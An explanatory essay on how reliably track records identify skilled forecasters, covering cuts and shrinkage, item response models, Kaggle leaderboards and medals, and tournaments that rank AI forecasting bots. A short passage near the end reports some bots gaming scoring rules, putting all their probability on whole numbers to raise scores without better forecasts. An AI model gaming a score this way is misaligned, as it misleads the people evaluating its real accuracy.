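People who survive three strict cuts are on average two standard deviations above the field in skill. But the cuts also reject 45 of the 60 best people, because one bad round is enough to eliminate someone. A single top-10% cut rejects 38% of them. Averaging scores across rounds does a little better with the same data, since an excellent score in one round can offset a near miss in another. Keeping most of the best people requires a much longer list.

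A loose cut after the first round saves effort and barely changes who is selected. If the top third of the field advances and the organiser ranks those 1,000 people by their average over all three rounds, the final 32 will differ by less than one name on average from the 32 chosen without a cut. The organiser scores 5,000 entries instead of 9,000, and about 55 of the 60 most skilled people pass the cut. This works only if the first round still counts in the final average.

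Contestants often have records of different lengths, and ranking them by raw averages favours those with short records, whose scores are more extreme. The remedy is shrinkage, which applies the formula for regression to the mean to each contestant's whole record:

estimated skill = R × average score

where R is the reliability from the Spearman–Brown formula. Suppose that a single round has a reliability of 0.4. A newcomer who scores two standard deviations above average in one round has an estimated skill of 0.8, as before. A veteran who has averaged 1.3 over four rounds has a reliability of 0.73 and an estimated skill of 0.95. The veteran ranks higher despite the lower average.

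Shrinkage doesn't change the ranking when everyone has an equally long record, but it gives a more realistic estimate of how the winner will do next. That estimate depends on choosing the right mean, which for a forecaster from an elite team is the team's average, far above the public's.

### Getting more information from each question

The formulas so far treat every question as equally informative, which is rarely true. *An IRT forecasting model linking proper scoring rules to item response theory* gives the example of two elections, one with an unopposed candidate and one that is very close. An ordinary score gives a 95% forecast the same credit in both, though only the close race tests a forecaster.

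Item response models, which designers of standardised tests such as the SAT and GRE use, estimate how informative each question is. In the best-known version, the probability that someone answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates people near that difficulty. On a question with b = 0 and a = 2, someone one unit above average succeeds 88% of the time and someone one unit below succeeds 12% of the time. If a is only 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the answer reveals much less. The model estimates everyone's ability and every question's properties together, then gives more weight to the questions that separate people well.

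Himmelstein and colleagues adapted this approach to forecasts, which are not simply right or wrong. In their model, a forecast's accuracy depends on the question, the time left until it closes, the forecaster's skill multiplied by the question's discrimination, and luck. Including the time left removes the advantage of forecasting late. They compared the model with two simpler methods. One measures how far each person's accuracy is from the average on each question. The other, a hierarchical model, also adjusts for timing but assumes all questions separate people equally well.

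Changing what forecasters report, or what organisers score it against, can also help. Most contests ask for the probability of an event. For a quantity such as a petrol price, organisers can instead ask for quantiles, which are the values that the forecaster thinks the price has a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of being below. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* compares the two formats on the same 36 questions with 1,147 participants. Quantile forecasts needed fewer questions to reach a suitable reliability, but more people made errors or seemed to misunderstand the task.

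Organisers can also score people against the crowd's forecast, as Srinivasan and colleagues do with the most accurate contestants. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* studied 894 people and found that this method measured skill more efficiently than scoring against outcomes. Organisers could also use it before any question had closed. Its weakness is that a contestant who copies the crowd will score very well, while one who forecasts better than the crowd will lose points for differing from it.

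### Track records, effort and psychological tests

Himmelstein and colleagues also measured how quickly a track record becomes useful. Their data came from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which IARPA ran after the Good Judgment Project's tournament. The 2018 season had 188 questions and used unpaid volunteers, 326 of whom made at least five forecasts. The 2019 season had 398 questions and 547 paid participants from Mechanical Turk. Before forecasting, the volunteers spent an average of 51 minutes on tests of reasoning, number skills, thinking style and political knowledge.

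On their own, the tests and basic personal details such as education explained 14% of the differences in accuracy between people in 2018 and 11% in 2019. The researchers then sorted the 2018 questions by closing date and, after every ten questions, estimated each person's skill from their record so far. They used this estimate, along with test scores, personal details and activity (how many forecasts someone had made and on how many questions), to predict accuracy on the last 108 questions.

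After 20 questions had closed, past performance (accuracy and activity together) already predicted later accuracy better than the tests did. Until about 40 questions had closed, the most useful part of the record was the number of forecasts a person had made. People who keep updating their forecasts tend to be more accurate, and effort is apparent sooner than accuracy. After 40 questions, estimated skill was the best single predictor.

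After 80 questions, the full set of predictors explained 34% of the differences in later accuracy with the simple method, 41% with the hierarchical method and 57% with the item response model. By then the average person had made 203 forecasts, including updates. The paid participants of 2019 had made far fewer after 80 questions, and for them the item response model explained only 35%. After 200 questions it explained 53%, compared with 41% for the simple method. Activity mattered less in 2019, probably because everyone had to make at least five forecasts in each weekly session to be paid.

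These percentages exaggerate how well the methods would work for someone hiring forecasters, because they describe how well a model with many predictors fits the same questions used to build it. In a stricter test, the researchers built the predictions on earlier questions and checked them on later ones. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy.

| Basis of the prediction | 2018 | 2019 |
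|---|---|---|
| Tests and personal details only | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Record, simple method | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Record, hierarchical method | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Record, item response model | 0.41 | 0.55 |

Adjusting for timing clearly helped, but the item response model was not significantly better than the hierarchical one, which runs in seconds instead of an hour or more. The tests are most useful before anyone has a track record. Across the two years, adding them to the track record improved the predictions only for the simple method in 2018, and only very slightly.

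A rough measure of skill was enough for combining forecasts. In 2018 the plain average of all forecasts had a Brier score of 0.271. Giving more weight to people with better test results reduced it to 0.239, and the most sophisticated combination of tests and records reached 0.236. An organiser who only needs a good crowd forecast can therefore stop measuring skill much earlier than one who must identify the best individual.

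### Short tests of forecasting ability

Since 2024, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities have tried to replace months of questions with a short test. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024, *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*) gave 170 people recruited on Facebook a battery of tests that produced 20 scores and took about 103 minutes. The average score correlated at 0.70 with accuracy on 15 forecasting questions. In a larger study, with 1,194 people and 36 questions, the correlation was about 0.67.

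Much shorter versions did nearly as well. A 17-minute subset had a correlation of 0.61 in the first study, and a 38-minute subset had 0.67. One of the most informative tests per minute measures denominator neglect, the tendency to treat 9 in 100 as a better chance than 1 in 10 because 9 is the larger number. Merkle and colleagues also simulated an adaptive version, which uses an item response model to choose each person's next test based on their results so far. Testing beyond about an hour added almost nothing. Most people got the tests in much the same order, so a fixed sequence would work about as well.

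A correlation of 0.67 is three times what Himmelstein and colleagues found for similar tests, and about as high as the correlation between whole years in the Good Judgment Project. This is probably partly because everyone answered the same questions at the same time, which made accuracy easier to measure. The participants also came from the general public, so they probably included people who struggled with the quantile format, whom tests of number skills would be good at identifying. The same tests should predict accuracy much less well among keen volunteers, who differ less from one another.

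*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* combines cognitive tasks with real forecasting questions. It takes an hour and explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy on a wide variety of events. According to *Telling the Future*, an earlier version explained more than 60%, and the cognitive tasks alone about 40%. Results for the full test take a month or more because the forecasting questions have to resolve first.

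*Telling the Future* notes that the test is better at finding the worst forecasters than the best. The top 20% of those who took it forecast about as accurately as superforecasters, but only two thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so inviting only the top quarter would exclude a third of them. Merkle and colleagues' cognitive tests also reveal more about people of low ability. Harder questions might help. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, an item response analysis of the test's forecasting questions by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, found that the difficult ones measure skilled forecasters better.

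## Whether a record carries over to new tasks: Kaggle and forecasts about AI

A track record measures skill at the kind of task it covers. Someone who forecasts elections accurately two years running may still be poor at forecasting progress in AI, even if luck played no part in the election record.

The correlation between two records on different kinds of task is

ρ × √(r₁ × r₂)

where ρ is the correlation between the two underlying skills and r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the records. Suppose that skill at elections and skill at AI questions correlate at 0.5, and that each record has a reliability of 0.8. The records then correlate at 0.4, so a forecaster two standard deviations above average on elections should expect to be 0.8 above average on AI questions. Thousands more election questions would bring r₁ close to 1, but would raise the expected AI score only to about 0.9. Only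 questions about AI can show how good someone is at the rest.

Kaggle, a website that has run machine-learning contests since 2010, gives people new tasks by design. Organisations post a dataset and a rule for scoring predictions, and entrants compete to build the most accurate model. Entrants have had to predict the daily sales of items at Walmart, the closing prices of shares on Nasdaq, and the genetic type of a brain tumour from scans. The tasks still have a lot in common, since nearly all involve training a model on data.

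### Two leaderboards in one contest

In the usual Kaggle format, entrants receive the test data without the answers and submit predictions for all of it. Kaggle randomly divides the answers into a public set and a private set, without disclosing which answers are in each. During the contest, a public leaderboard shows how submissions score on the public set. Kaggle releases scores on the private set at the end, and these decide who wins.

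The two leaderboards are a small test of persistence because the private one scores the same entries on fresh examples. An entry that ranked high because it happened to suit the public examples should fall on the private leaderboard. Repeated submissions make such luck more likely. If a team submits 100 equally good versions of a model, and luck independently moves each one's public accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points, the best public score will typically be 0.5 points too high. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting to the test set.

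Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, measured overfitting in 120 Kaggle contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. Public and private scores agreed closely in all but one of the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy. In the four contests with the most submissions, the gap was at most about one percentage point among the best 10% of submissions, which had the most opportunity to overfit. The gaps were often larger than a random split of the test data would produce, but too small to change the conclusions. The worst discrepancies came from contests with unusual splits or tiny test sets, and Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 10,000 test examples.

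Ranks can change a lot even when scores hardly move. Suppose the public and private sets are the same size, and luck gives each model's accuracy a standard deviation of 0.2 points on either set. If true accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points across the whole field, scores on the two leaderboards correlate at 5² / (5² + 0.2²), or more than 0.99. If true accuracy has a standard deviation of only 0.1 points among the top hundred teams, their scores correlate at 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.2²), or 0.2. Kaggle users call this change in ranks a shake-up. It can be large without any overfitting, so Roelofs and colleagues compared scores instead of ranks.

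In *Kaggle Chronicles*, a study of the site's first 15 years, Bönisch and Losaria (2025) found that scores typically moved by 5–10% of the range of public scores between the public and private leaderboards. Some of the largest shifts came when the private data covered a later period. In the Walmart contest, many top teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05 because sales had risen in June in previous years. When sales did not rise as expected in June 2016, some teams in the public top 100 fell a long way, while others that had avoided the multipliers rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places. A team's record on one month's sales was a poor guide to its results on the next, even though the shops and products were the same.

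Even perfect agreement between the leaderboards would be weak evidence of how an entrant will do in the next contest, because someone who happens to know the subject, has a free month or picks the right method early will benefit on both. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Who will Win the Data Science Competition?*, found that top-ranked teams tend to keep their lead for the rest of a contest, but this too is persistence on a single task.

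### Why most winners are first-time winners

Testing whether success carries over requires following people from contest to contest. In *What makes a winning entry in a Machine Learning competition?*, Carlens (2021) reported that over 80% of the winners of machine-learning contests in 2020, on Kaggle and other platforms, had never won before. Carlens concluded that repeat winners don't generally dominate and that newcomers "as a group have a much better chance of winning".

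Newcomers can win most contests even when each past winner is much more likely to win than each newcomer. Suppose a contest has 1,000 entries, 20 from past winners and 980 from people who have never won, and each past winner's entry is ten times as likely to win as a newcomer's. Each past winner then has a 10 in 1,180 chance of winning, or 0.85%, and each newcomer has a 0.085% chance. Together, the newcomers would win 980 / 1,180, or 83%, of such contests.

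The share of first-time winners is therefore uninformative unless we know who entered. The table shows how large an advantage past winners must have if newcomers win 80% of contests.

| Past winners' share of entries | Their chance per entry, relative to a newcomer's |
|---|---|
| 20% | the same |
| 10% | 2.3 times |
| 5% | 4.8 times |
| 2% | 12 times |
| 1% | 25 times |

Carlens's figure of nearly 20% repeat winners suggests that past winners have a large advantage, unless they enter far more often than everyone else. The figure would mean no advantage if past winners also made up 20% of entries, but their share was probably far lower. Kaggle and several other platforms averaged more than a thousand competitors per contest, and each contest adds only one winning team to the pool of past winners.

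The figure also depends on whether one counts people or teams. If a past winner and four newcomers win together, 80% of the team's members are first-time winners, but the team includes a repeat winner. Records that begin too late also overstate the share of first-time winners, because they miss earlier wins. Carlens had been tracking contests only since the end of 2019.

### Medals and later results

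A better test is how previously successful entrants rank in later contests, whether or not they win. Kaggle awards medals for high finishes and uses them to assign lifetime tiers called Expert, Master and Grandmaster. In *Stranded Credentials*, Yao (2026) measured how well medals predict later results, using 444,698 participations by 197,561 people in 214 contests that closed between 2018 and 2025. Yao compared people only with others in the same contest, so everyone in a comparison faced the same task.

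In contests that closed before the release of ChatGPT, someone with one medal from the past year finished 10 to 12 percentile points higher than someone with none. A medal more than a year old added only about one or two points. Medals from the past year provided 99% of the predictive power of all medals in contests that closed before ChatGPT's release, and 95% from 2023 onwards.

Recent success on Kaggle carries over to new datasets. When Yao picked the 10% of entrants with the highest lifetime tiers in each contest, 31.8% of them finished in the top tenth, against 13.9% of entrants picked at random. The random figure is above 10% probably because leading teams have more members. On the bell-curve assumption, the result implies a correlation of about 0.36 between past and later standing, close to the figure for ordinary poll forecasters in the Good Judgment Project. Across the whole field,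 tiers explained only about 5% of the variance in results (a correlation of about 0.22), partly because they sort everyone into just four classes.

Some of this persistence probably reflects effort. Anyone can enter a Kaggle contest, and people with a recent medal are less likely to quit after one submission. Reliable effort may be as useful to an employer as ability, but it may disappear when there is no contest to win.

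Yao does not attribute the loss of predictive power after a year to any single cause. The medal holder's skill or effort may fade, or the tools and tasks may change. Bönisch and Losaria found that XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees, dominated contest notebooks from 2015 to 2017, before LightGBM and then neural networks took over. An old medal may therefore show mastery of methods that no longer win. Part of people's accuracy in the Good Judgment Project also seemed to last only one season.

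Kaggle's tiers don't reflect any of this, because a medal counts the same whatever its age. Yao built an alternative index that gave recent medals more weight, with weights estimated from contests held before ChatGPT's release. In contests from 2023 onwards, the index explained results about 13% better than the tiers did. The people it selected also did better on average, whether Yao chose the top 10% or the top 25%. The tiers were still better at finding exceptional performers, with 31.8% of their top 10% finishing in the top tenth, compared with 29.5% for the index. Recent results are therefore the better guide for an organiser who wants a good group, but lifetime honours are also useful for finding a possible winner.

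### Teams, shared code and AI agents

Every member of a Kaggle team gets credit for the team's result, so a medal may reflect a teammate's skill. But 73% of the participations in Yao's data were solo, and Yao got the same results when counting only solo entrants, and again when crediting only the team member who submitted the entry. A change of team can still greatly affect an individual's results. Liu and colleagues found that teams whose members had varied backgrounds tended to do better, and a good member of such a team might do worse alone.

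Entrants also share code, and by 2025 Kaggle's archive held about 5.9 million public notebooks that anyone can copy and build on. A newcomer who starts from a strong notebook is close to the leaders on the first day. This narrows the differences in skill across the field, so luck decides more of the ranking. Copying also means that entrants can get lucky together. If a popular notebook happens to suit the private data, everyone who used it moves up, much as a fashionable investment style lifts many funds at once. Roelofs and colleagues suspected that many submissions were similar because people had trained their models with the same standard software.

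AI agents now compete for the same medals. *Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance* (2024) credits an AI system called Agent K with several gold-level results, four of them in contests where Kaggle awards medals. To compare the strength of the fields, the paper gives every human entrant an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, based on their private leaderboard ranks. Stronger data scientists tended to enter the contests that award medals, so a gold-level result elsewhere was easier to get. Tests on finished contests may also overstate an agent's skill, because top teams often publish their methods afterwards and the agent's underlying model may have trained on them. Its success could then come partly from memory, which would not help with a new dataset.

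People use AI too, and Kaggle allows it, but a comparison of two contest formats offers some evidence that AI has not made medals meaningless. In the older format, entrants upload predictions, while in the newer one Kaggle runs their programs on hidden data. Yao compared contests before ChatGPT with those from 2023 onwards and found that medals from the older format lost 82% of their predictive power, while medals from the newer one became somewhat more informative. If AI had simply made entrants more equal, medals from both formats should have become less predictive.

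About half of the older-format medals' loss of predictive value came from their age. In 2016, Kaggle ran 26 medal contests in the older format and none in the newer one. In 2024, it ran 3 in the older format and 24 in the newer one, so few people were winning new medals in the older format. Yao attributes only about a quarter of the loss to medals of a given age becoming less informative, and much of the rest remains unexplained. These results don't show what entrants could do without AI, because a recent medal reflects both the person and the tools they used.

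### Forecasts about AI

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers rare evidence of how people with strong records on world events do on questions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it over four months in 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast catastrophic risks and related developments, with incentives for accuracy and for writing arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They made their last updates on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

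By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
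| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts did so by less, giving each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, together they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended largely on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one observation than to four.

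The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, compared with the experts' $3.50 and an actual cost of $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with the experts' 0.60 million and an actual 0.01 million. On both AI and climate technology, the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, which made their forecasts better when progress was slow but worse when it was fast. The climate results alone might have made this caution look like a general skill.

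Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, about the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at around the 3rd percentile. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. A long record of accuracy was therefore a good reason to prefer superforecasters to the public, but not to specialists.

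The tournament can't show how much of the superforecasters' skill carries over to AI, because it changed both the subject and the time horizon. Good Judgment Project questions usually stayed open for about three months, while the tournament's were about events two or three years away. The superforecasters might have done better on AI questions that closed within three months, or just as badly on geopolitical questions with a three-year horizon. Estimating ρ would require scoring the same people on both subjects over the same horizon.

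The organisers also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-term risks to trust. They found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100. Noise alone is unlikely to have hidden a strong link. If scores became reliable at the same rate as in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, 38 questions would give a reliability of about 0.6, which would shrink a true correlation by only about a fifth. But the result shows only that more accurate forecasters did not tend to give higher or lower estimates. Nobody can yet test whether their estimates for 2100 will prove more accurate.

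The next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. A yes would count heavily against the superforecasters, but a no would barely separate the groups, because both Brier penalties would be below 0.01.

Anyone choosing forecasters for AI questions should give most weight to their results on AI questions, and should count results on several benchmarks that rise together as little more than one result. For people without such a record, success at forecasting geopolitics is still useful evidence that they will forecast AI better than the public. Combining forecasts also helps. The median forecast of the tournament's participants was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, though it did not beat extending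 the trend.

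## Choosing automated forecasters

AI systems now forecast world events about as well as the best people. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, credits this mostly to specialised systems from startups such as Mantic and Preseen, with general models like ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind. These specialised bots are usually language models inside a harness, which is software that searches for news, runs the model several times and combines the answers. Many bots have track records, so a buyer can check whether last season's leaders led again, though it isn't obvious what counts as leading again when the forecaster is a machine.

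### What counts as a round

Running a bot twice on the same questions shows how much its answers vary at random. Metaculus's own bots reduce this noise by forecasting each question five times and combining the results. But reruns don't test persistence, because every run is scored against the same outcomes. A bot that gives 60% to fifty-fifty events will score well in every rerun if most of those events happened. Reruns can therefore agree almost perfectly even when the ranking is due entirely to luck.

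Running an unchanged bot on new questions tests whether its earlier rank reflected skill. In the second quarter of 2025, a bot that used OpenAI's o3 model came 2nd of 96 in Metaculus's tournament. Metaculus ran o3 again in early 2026 with nearly the same prompt, and it finished outside the top 20 of 173, according to Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results*. Among Metaculus's own bots, it fell from a clear first to fourth of 65. The model was the same, but its knowledge was more out of date. Many rivals also had newer models, so, as with MacKay, the lower rank doesn't necessarily mean worse forecasts.

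When a bot appears to repeat a top performance, the later result usually belongs to its successor. Developers could change their bots even during a season, so one name on the leaderboard may cover several systems. Such a record is some evidence of the developer's ability to keep up, but much weaker evidence about the system now on sale. Metaculus ran GPT-5.1 and its successor GPT-5.2 with the same prompt and gave each a peer score, where 0 is average accuracy and higher is better. GPT-5.1 led 11.3 to 8.6 with high reasoning effort, and GPT-5.2 led 6.5 to 4.6 with standard effort. Both gaps are within the margin of error. The effort setting mattered more, and high effort scored better in all eight pairs that Metaculus tested.

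Replacement also makes records go out of date quickly. Among outside developers who answered Metaculus's spring survey, the ten best-placed all used GPT-5.2 or later, and nine used GPT-5.4. The spring tournament ended in mid-April, but Metaculus did not publish the full analysis until 2 September, after the summer season's questions had closed. Metaculus's *FutureEval* (2026) estimates that a good harness improves forecasts about as much as nine months of model progress, so a harness that isn't updated loses its advantage within a year. Metaculus also runs two-week rounds, which suit such short-lived systems better.

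### Metaculus's bot tournaments

Metaculus launched its bot tournaments in July 2024. It asked bots 402 questions in the last quarter of that year, 424 in the first quarter of 2025, 348 in the second and 327 in spring 2026. About 100 of each season's questions also went to ten professionals, whom Metaculus chooses for their records on its site and their clear reasoning. It then compares the professionals' combined forecast with that of ten leading bots. For an event that happens, the score is

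100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

If the bots said 60% and the professionals 75%, the bots score −22. A score of 0 means equal accuracy.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
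| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, which implies the range in the last row, from the professionals being six points ahead to six points behind. The summer result is a statistical tie, but it doesn't prove the two sides are equal, and it is less precise than the spring result. The spring scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points across questions, so by the earlier formula for comparing two contestants, confirming a true gap of 1.25 points would take about 1,650 shared questions, or more than sixteen seasons. The gap was 20 points in 2025, and the change since then is far too large to be luck.

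In spring, nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, and in summer four did. Metaculus warns that luck can easily put someone in the wrong place in a ranking of so many individuals.

### How Metaculus picks the ten bots

Scoring the ten best bots on the same questions used to choose them would overstate their skill, because any luck that helped a bot into the top ten would count again in the comparison with people. Metaculus avoids this by using separate questions for the comparison. In late 2024 it chose the team using 280 questions that only bots answered, then compared it with people on 122 others. In spring 2026 it used 198 scored questions to choose the team and 99 for the comparison.

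In the spring tables, six of the ten bots chosen on the first set were also among the ten best on the second, while luck alone would produce fewer than one. Assuming a bell curve, that implies a correlation of roughly 0.85, though ten bots are too few for a precise figure. Both sets came from the same weeks, so this correlation is comparable to the 0.75 between halves of the Good Judgment forecasters' questions, not to their correlations between years.

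That correlation allows a rough estimate of the bias that Metaculus avoided. A leading bot's average over 99 questions had a standard error of about 4 points, and the top ten of 173 bots average about two standard deviations above the field, so luck would add about 2 × 4 × √(1 − 0.85), or 3 points, to their scores. Choosing the team and scoring it on the same questions could have turned the bots' narrow spring defeat into a win. The summer result is free of the bias if Metaculus chose that team the same way. Trying many team sizes and reporting the best would bring some of the bias back. Metaculus compared sizes from 1 to 150 in spring, and a team of four scored highest, but it kept ten for the main result.

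A few hundred questions were enough to separate good bots from poor ones, but not to rank the top ten reliably. The top ten's average peer scores in spring had a standard deviation of 2.1 points, about what luck alone would produce (2.2). Metaculus concluded that none of the ten was clearly better than the others.

Bots that lead one season have a mixed record in the next. Metaculus's best in-house bot placed 4th, 6th, 1st, 2nd, 10th and then 18th over the six tournaments to spring 2026, using a different model each time. A simple prompt on a strong new model was enough for a top place until rival developers built better harnesses. Panshul42's bot won the second quarter of 2025, according to Metaculus's *Announcing the Winners of the Q2 2025 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament*. In spring 2026, Panshul42 placed eighth among bots on the 99 shared questions but missed the overall top ten, which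 is a respectable repeat in a field that changes this fast.

### The Metaculus Cup

People and bots compete against each other in the Metaculus Cup, though bots can't win prizes. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that an in-house Metaculus bot running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551 in summer 2025 and 23rd of 539 that autumn. Much of its advantage over the whole field probably came from answering nearly every question, which makes the two high finishes weaker evidence of steady skill. Among entrants who answered more than 75% of the questions, it came 37th of 51 and then 23rd of 42.

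In spring 2026 a Preseen bot came third. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places when the summer Cup finished in September, the first time an AI had won. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places three weeks earlier. If all ten leaders had been equally good, bots would have taken the top two places 22% of the time (5/10 × 4/9). Holding half of the top ten is therefore better evidence of AI skill than taking first and second place. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, likens such results to exhibitions.

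Laertes, which led the Cup in August, had qualified for Metaculus's bot team in spring but was not among the ten best bots on the shared questions. Cassi came sixth in the spring bot tournament and was fourth in the Cup in August, while Mantic's bot came fourth and was then fifth. The same names keep appearing near the top in a different order, as one would expect if several systems are about equally good. Metaculus's next Cup, from 28 August 2026 to 1 January 2027, will show whether the summer's leaders stay near the top.

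### ForecastBench and market prices

ForecastBench's published index is a poor tool for studying persistence, although the benchmark continually scores new rounds of questions. *The Copier Line*, which re-analyses 33 rounds, finds that the superforecasters' index fell by 4.7 points in four months because the scale had moved, while their underlying score had not changed since July 2024. A drift of that size hides any plausible difference between leading systems, so a buyer should compare ranks or scores only within one date.

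In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* described the leading AI entries as at parity with them. The institute's test gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's lead over the superforecasters, and 0.14 to 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. None of these is close to significant. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is fair because teamwork and frequent updating explained part of the superforecasters' original advantage.

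*The Copier Line* applies a harder test by comparing forecasters with the market price. ForecastBench shows entrants this price on some questions, so anyone can score well by copying it. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than the price and none demonstrably beat it. If all 527 had only matched the price, about 26 would still have passed a 5% significance test by luck, so showing that a forecaster beat it requires a stricter standard.

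That result bears on claims about AI traders, which make money only if they beat the price. Evidence of their repeat success is thin and comes mostly from the sellers. Astral Codex Ten relays startup founders' claims of trading profits, but outsiders cannot test these claims. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, describes a system from the startup Samaya that beat analysts' earnings estimates 40 times out of 50. About three quarters of large American companies beat the analysts' estimates in a typical quarter, so a forecaster that simply added a little to every estimate would win about 37 or 38 times. Winning 40 times would therefore be unremarkable, even though coin flips would do as well only about once in 80,000 tries. The test also covered only one round of forecasts and involved no trades. To show repeat success, a trading record would need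 to cover several periods and count returns after costs. Even a skilled trader's returns could shrink as more money went into the strategy, as in Berk and Green's account of mutual funds.

### Many entries, shared errors and leaked answers

A developer can easily enter a dozen bots, which raises the chance that at least one ranks high by luck. If luck alone determined the ranking of 173 entrants, a single bot would have a 6% chance of reaching the top ten, while a developer with ten bots would have a 45% chance of getting at least one there if their results were independent. Preseen had two of the top five in spring, and a single firm's three entries led ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in July. Neither result is suspicious, but a developer's best entry should be judged as the best of several. In spring, Metaculus ran eleven bots that used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different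 search tools. Their scores were so close that noise could explain the differences, so the top-ranked bot was not necessarily better than the others.

Those calculations overstate the role of luck when bots make many of the same mistakes, as they do when they use the same few models and read the same news. If the errors of ten bots correlate at 0.8, their average is only as accurate as that of 1.2 independent bots, so nine bots agreeing may be little more reassuring than one. Metaculus's results are consistent with this. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten scored around −2 and larger teams did worse. In summer, the ten best bots scored −0.26, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

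Testing a bot on past events creates a different risk, because the model may have seen the answers in training, or its search tool may find pages written after the event. Such data leakage makes a bot look skilled on every old question set, so it passes a persistence test that uses them. If a bot has a Brier score of 0.20 on unseen questions and knows one answer in ten, its score improves to 0.18. Detecting a real skill gap of that size took 780 questions in the earlier example. According to Lightning Rod Labs' *AI Reaches Human Superforecaster Range* (2026), a vendor's account, ForecastBench avoids the problem by asking only about events that have not happened yet. Metaculus does the same, and also hides the professionals' forecasts so that bots cannot copy them.

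Bots can exploit the scoring rules too. Some put all their probability on whole numbers when a question allowed decimals, which raised their scores without improving their forecasts. People entering forecasts on screen could not do this. When Metaculus noticed, it converted such questions to a different format. Its software also rejects the very worst numerical forecasts, so bots avoid the penalty for them.

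### Thousands of questions at once

The great advantage of testing bots is speed. In the spring tournament, Metaculus opened a new question every two hours, day and night, and gave bots 90 minutes to answer. The professionals had three days for each question and answered only 99. A bot can answer the 780 questions in the earlier example within days, and a buyer can run fifty bots on all of them. Outcomes are scarce, however, because nobody can score a forecast until the event happens or fails to happen.

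Asking more questions at the same time also helps less than it seems, because thousands of questions about one month depend on the same elections, wars and share prices. If luck on any two questions has a correlation of 0.01, then 3,000 questions give as much information as about 97 independent ones, and no number of questions can give more than 100 would. *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* proposed giving less weight to questions that tend to resolve together, and Metaculus still does this for some questions. Spreading questions over many subjects and several months works better.

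A buyer can also run last year's version of a model beside this year's on the same questions, which is impossible with human forecasters. This works only if the supplier still offers the old version.

### A selection procedure

A buyer should ask each developer to submit one bot, with the model version, settings and search tools fixed, and to list any variants the developer tried. The buyer should also test three cheap baselines: the current market or crowd forecast, a forecast of no change, and the newest general model with a short prompt. A specialised bot that cannot beat these isn't worth paying for. On ForecastBench, the market price alone beat most entrants.

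Every entrant answers the same few hundred unresolved questions at the same time, without seeing the others' forecasts. The questions should open over several weeks and resemble those the buyer will ask, because skill may not carry over to other subjects. In spring 2026, 198 questions were enough to pick a strong group of bots. The order within that group is mostly noise, so the buyer keeps about ten of them and scores them on new questions in the following weeks. Picking a single winner after the first round would discard good systems and overstate the winner's accuracy.

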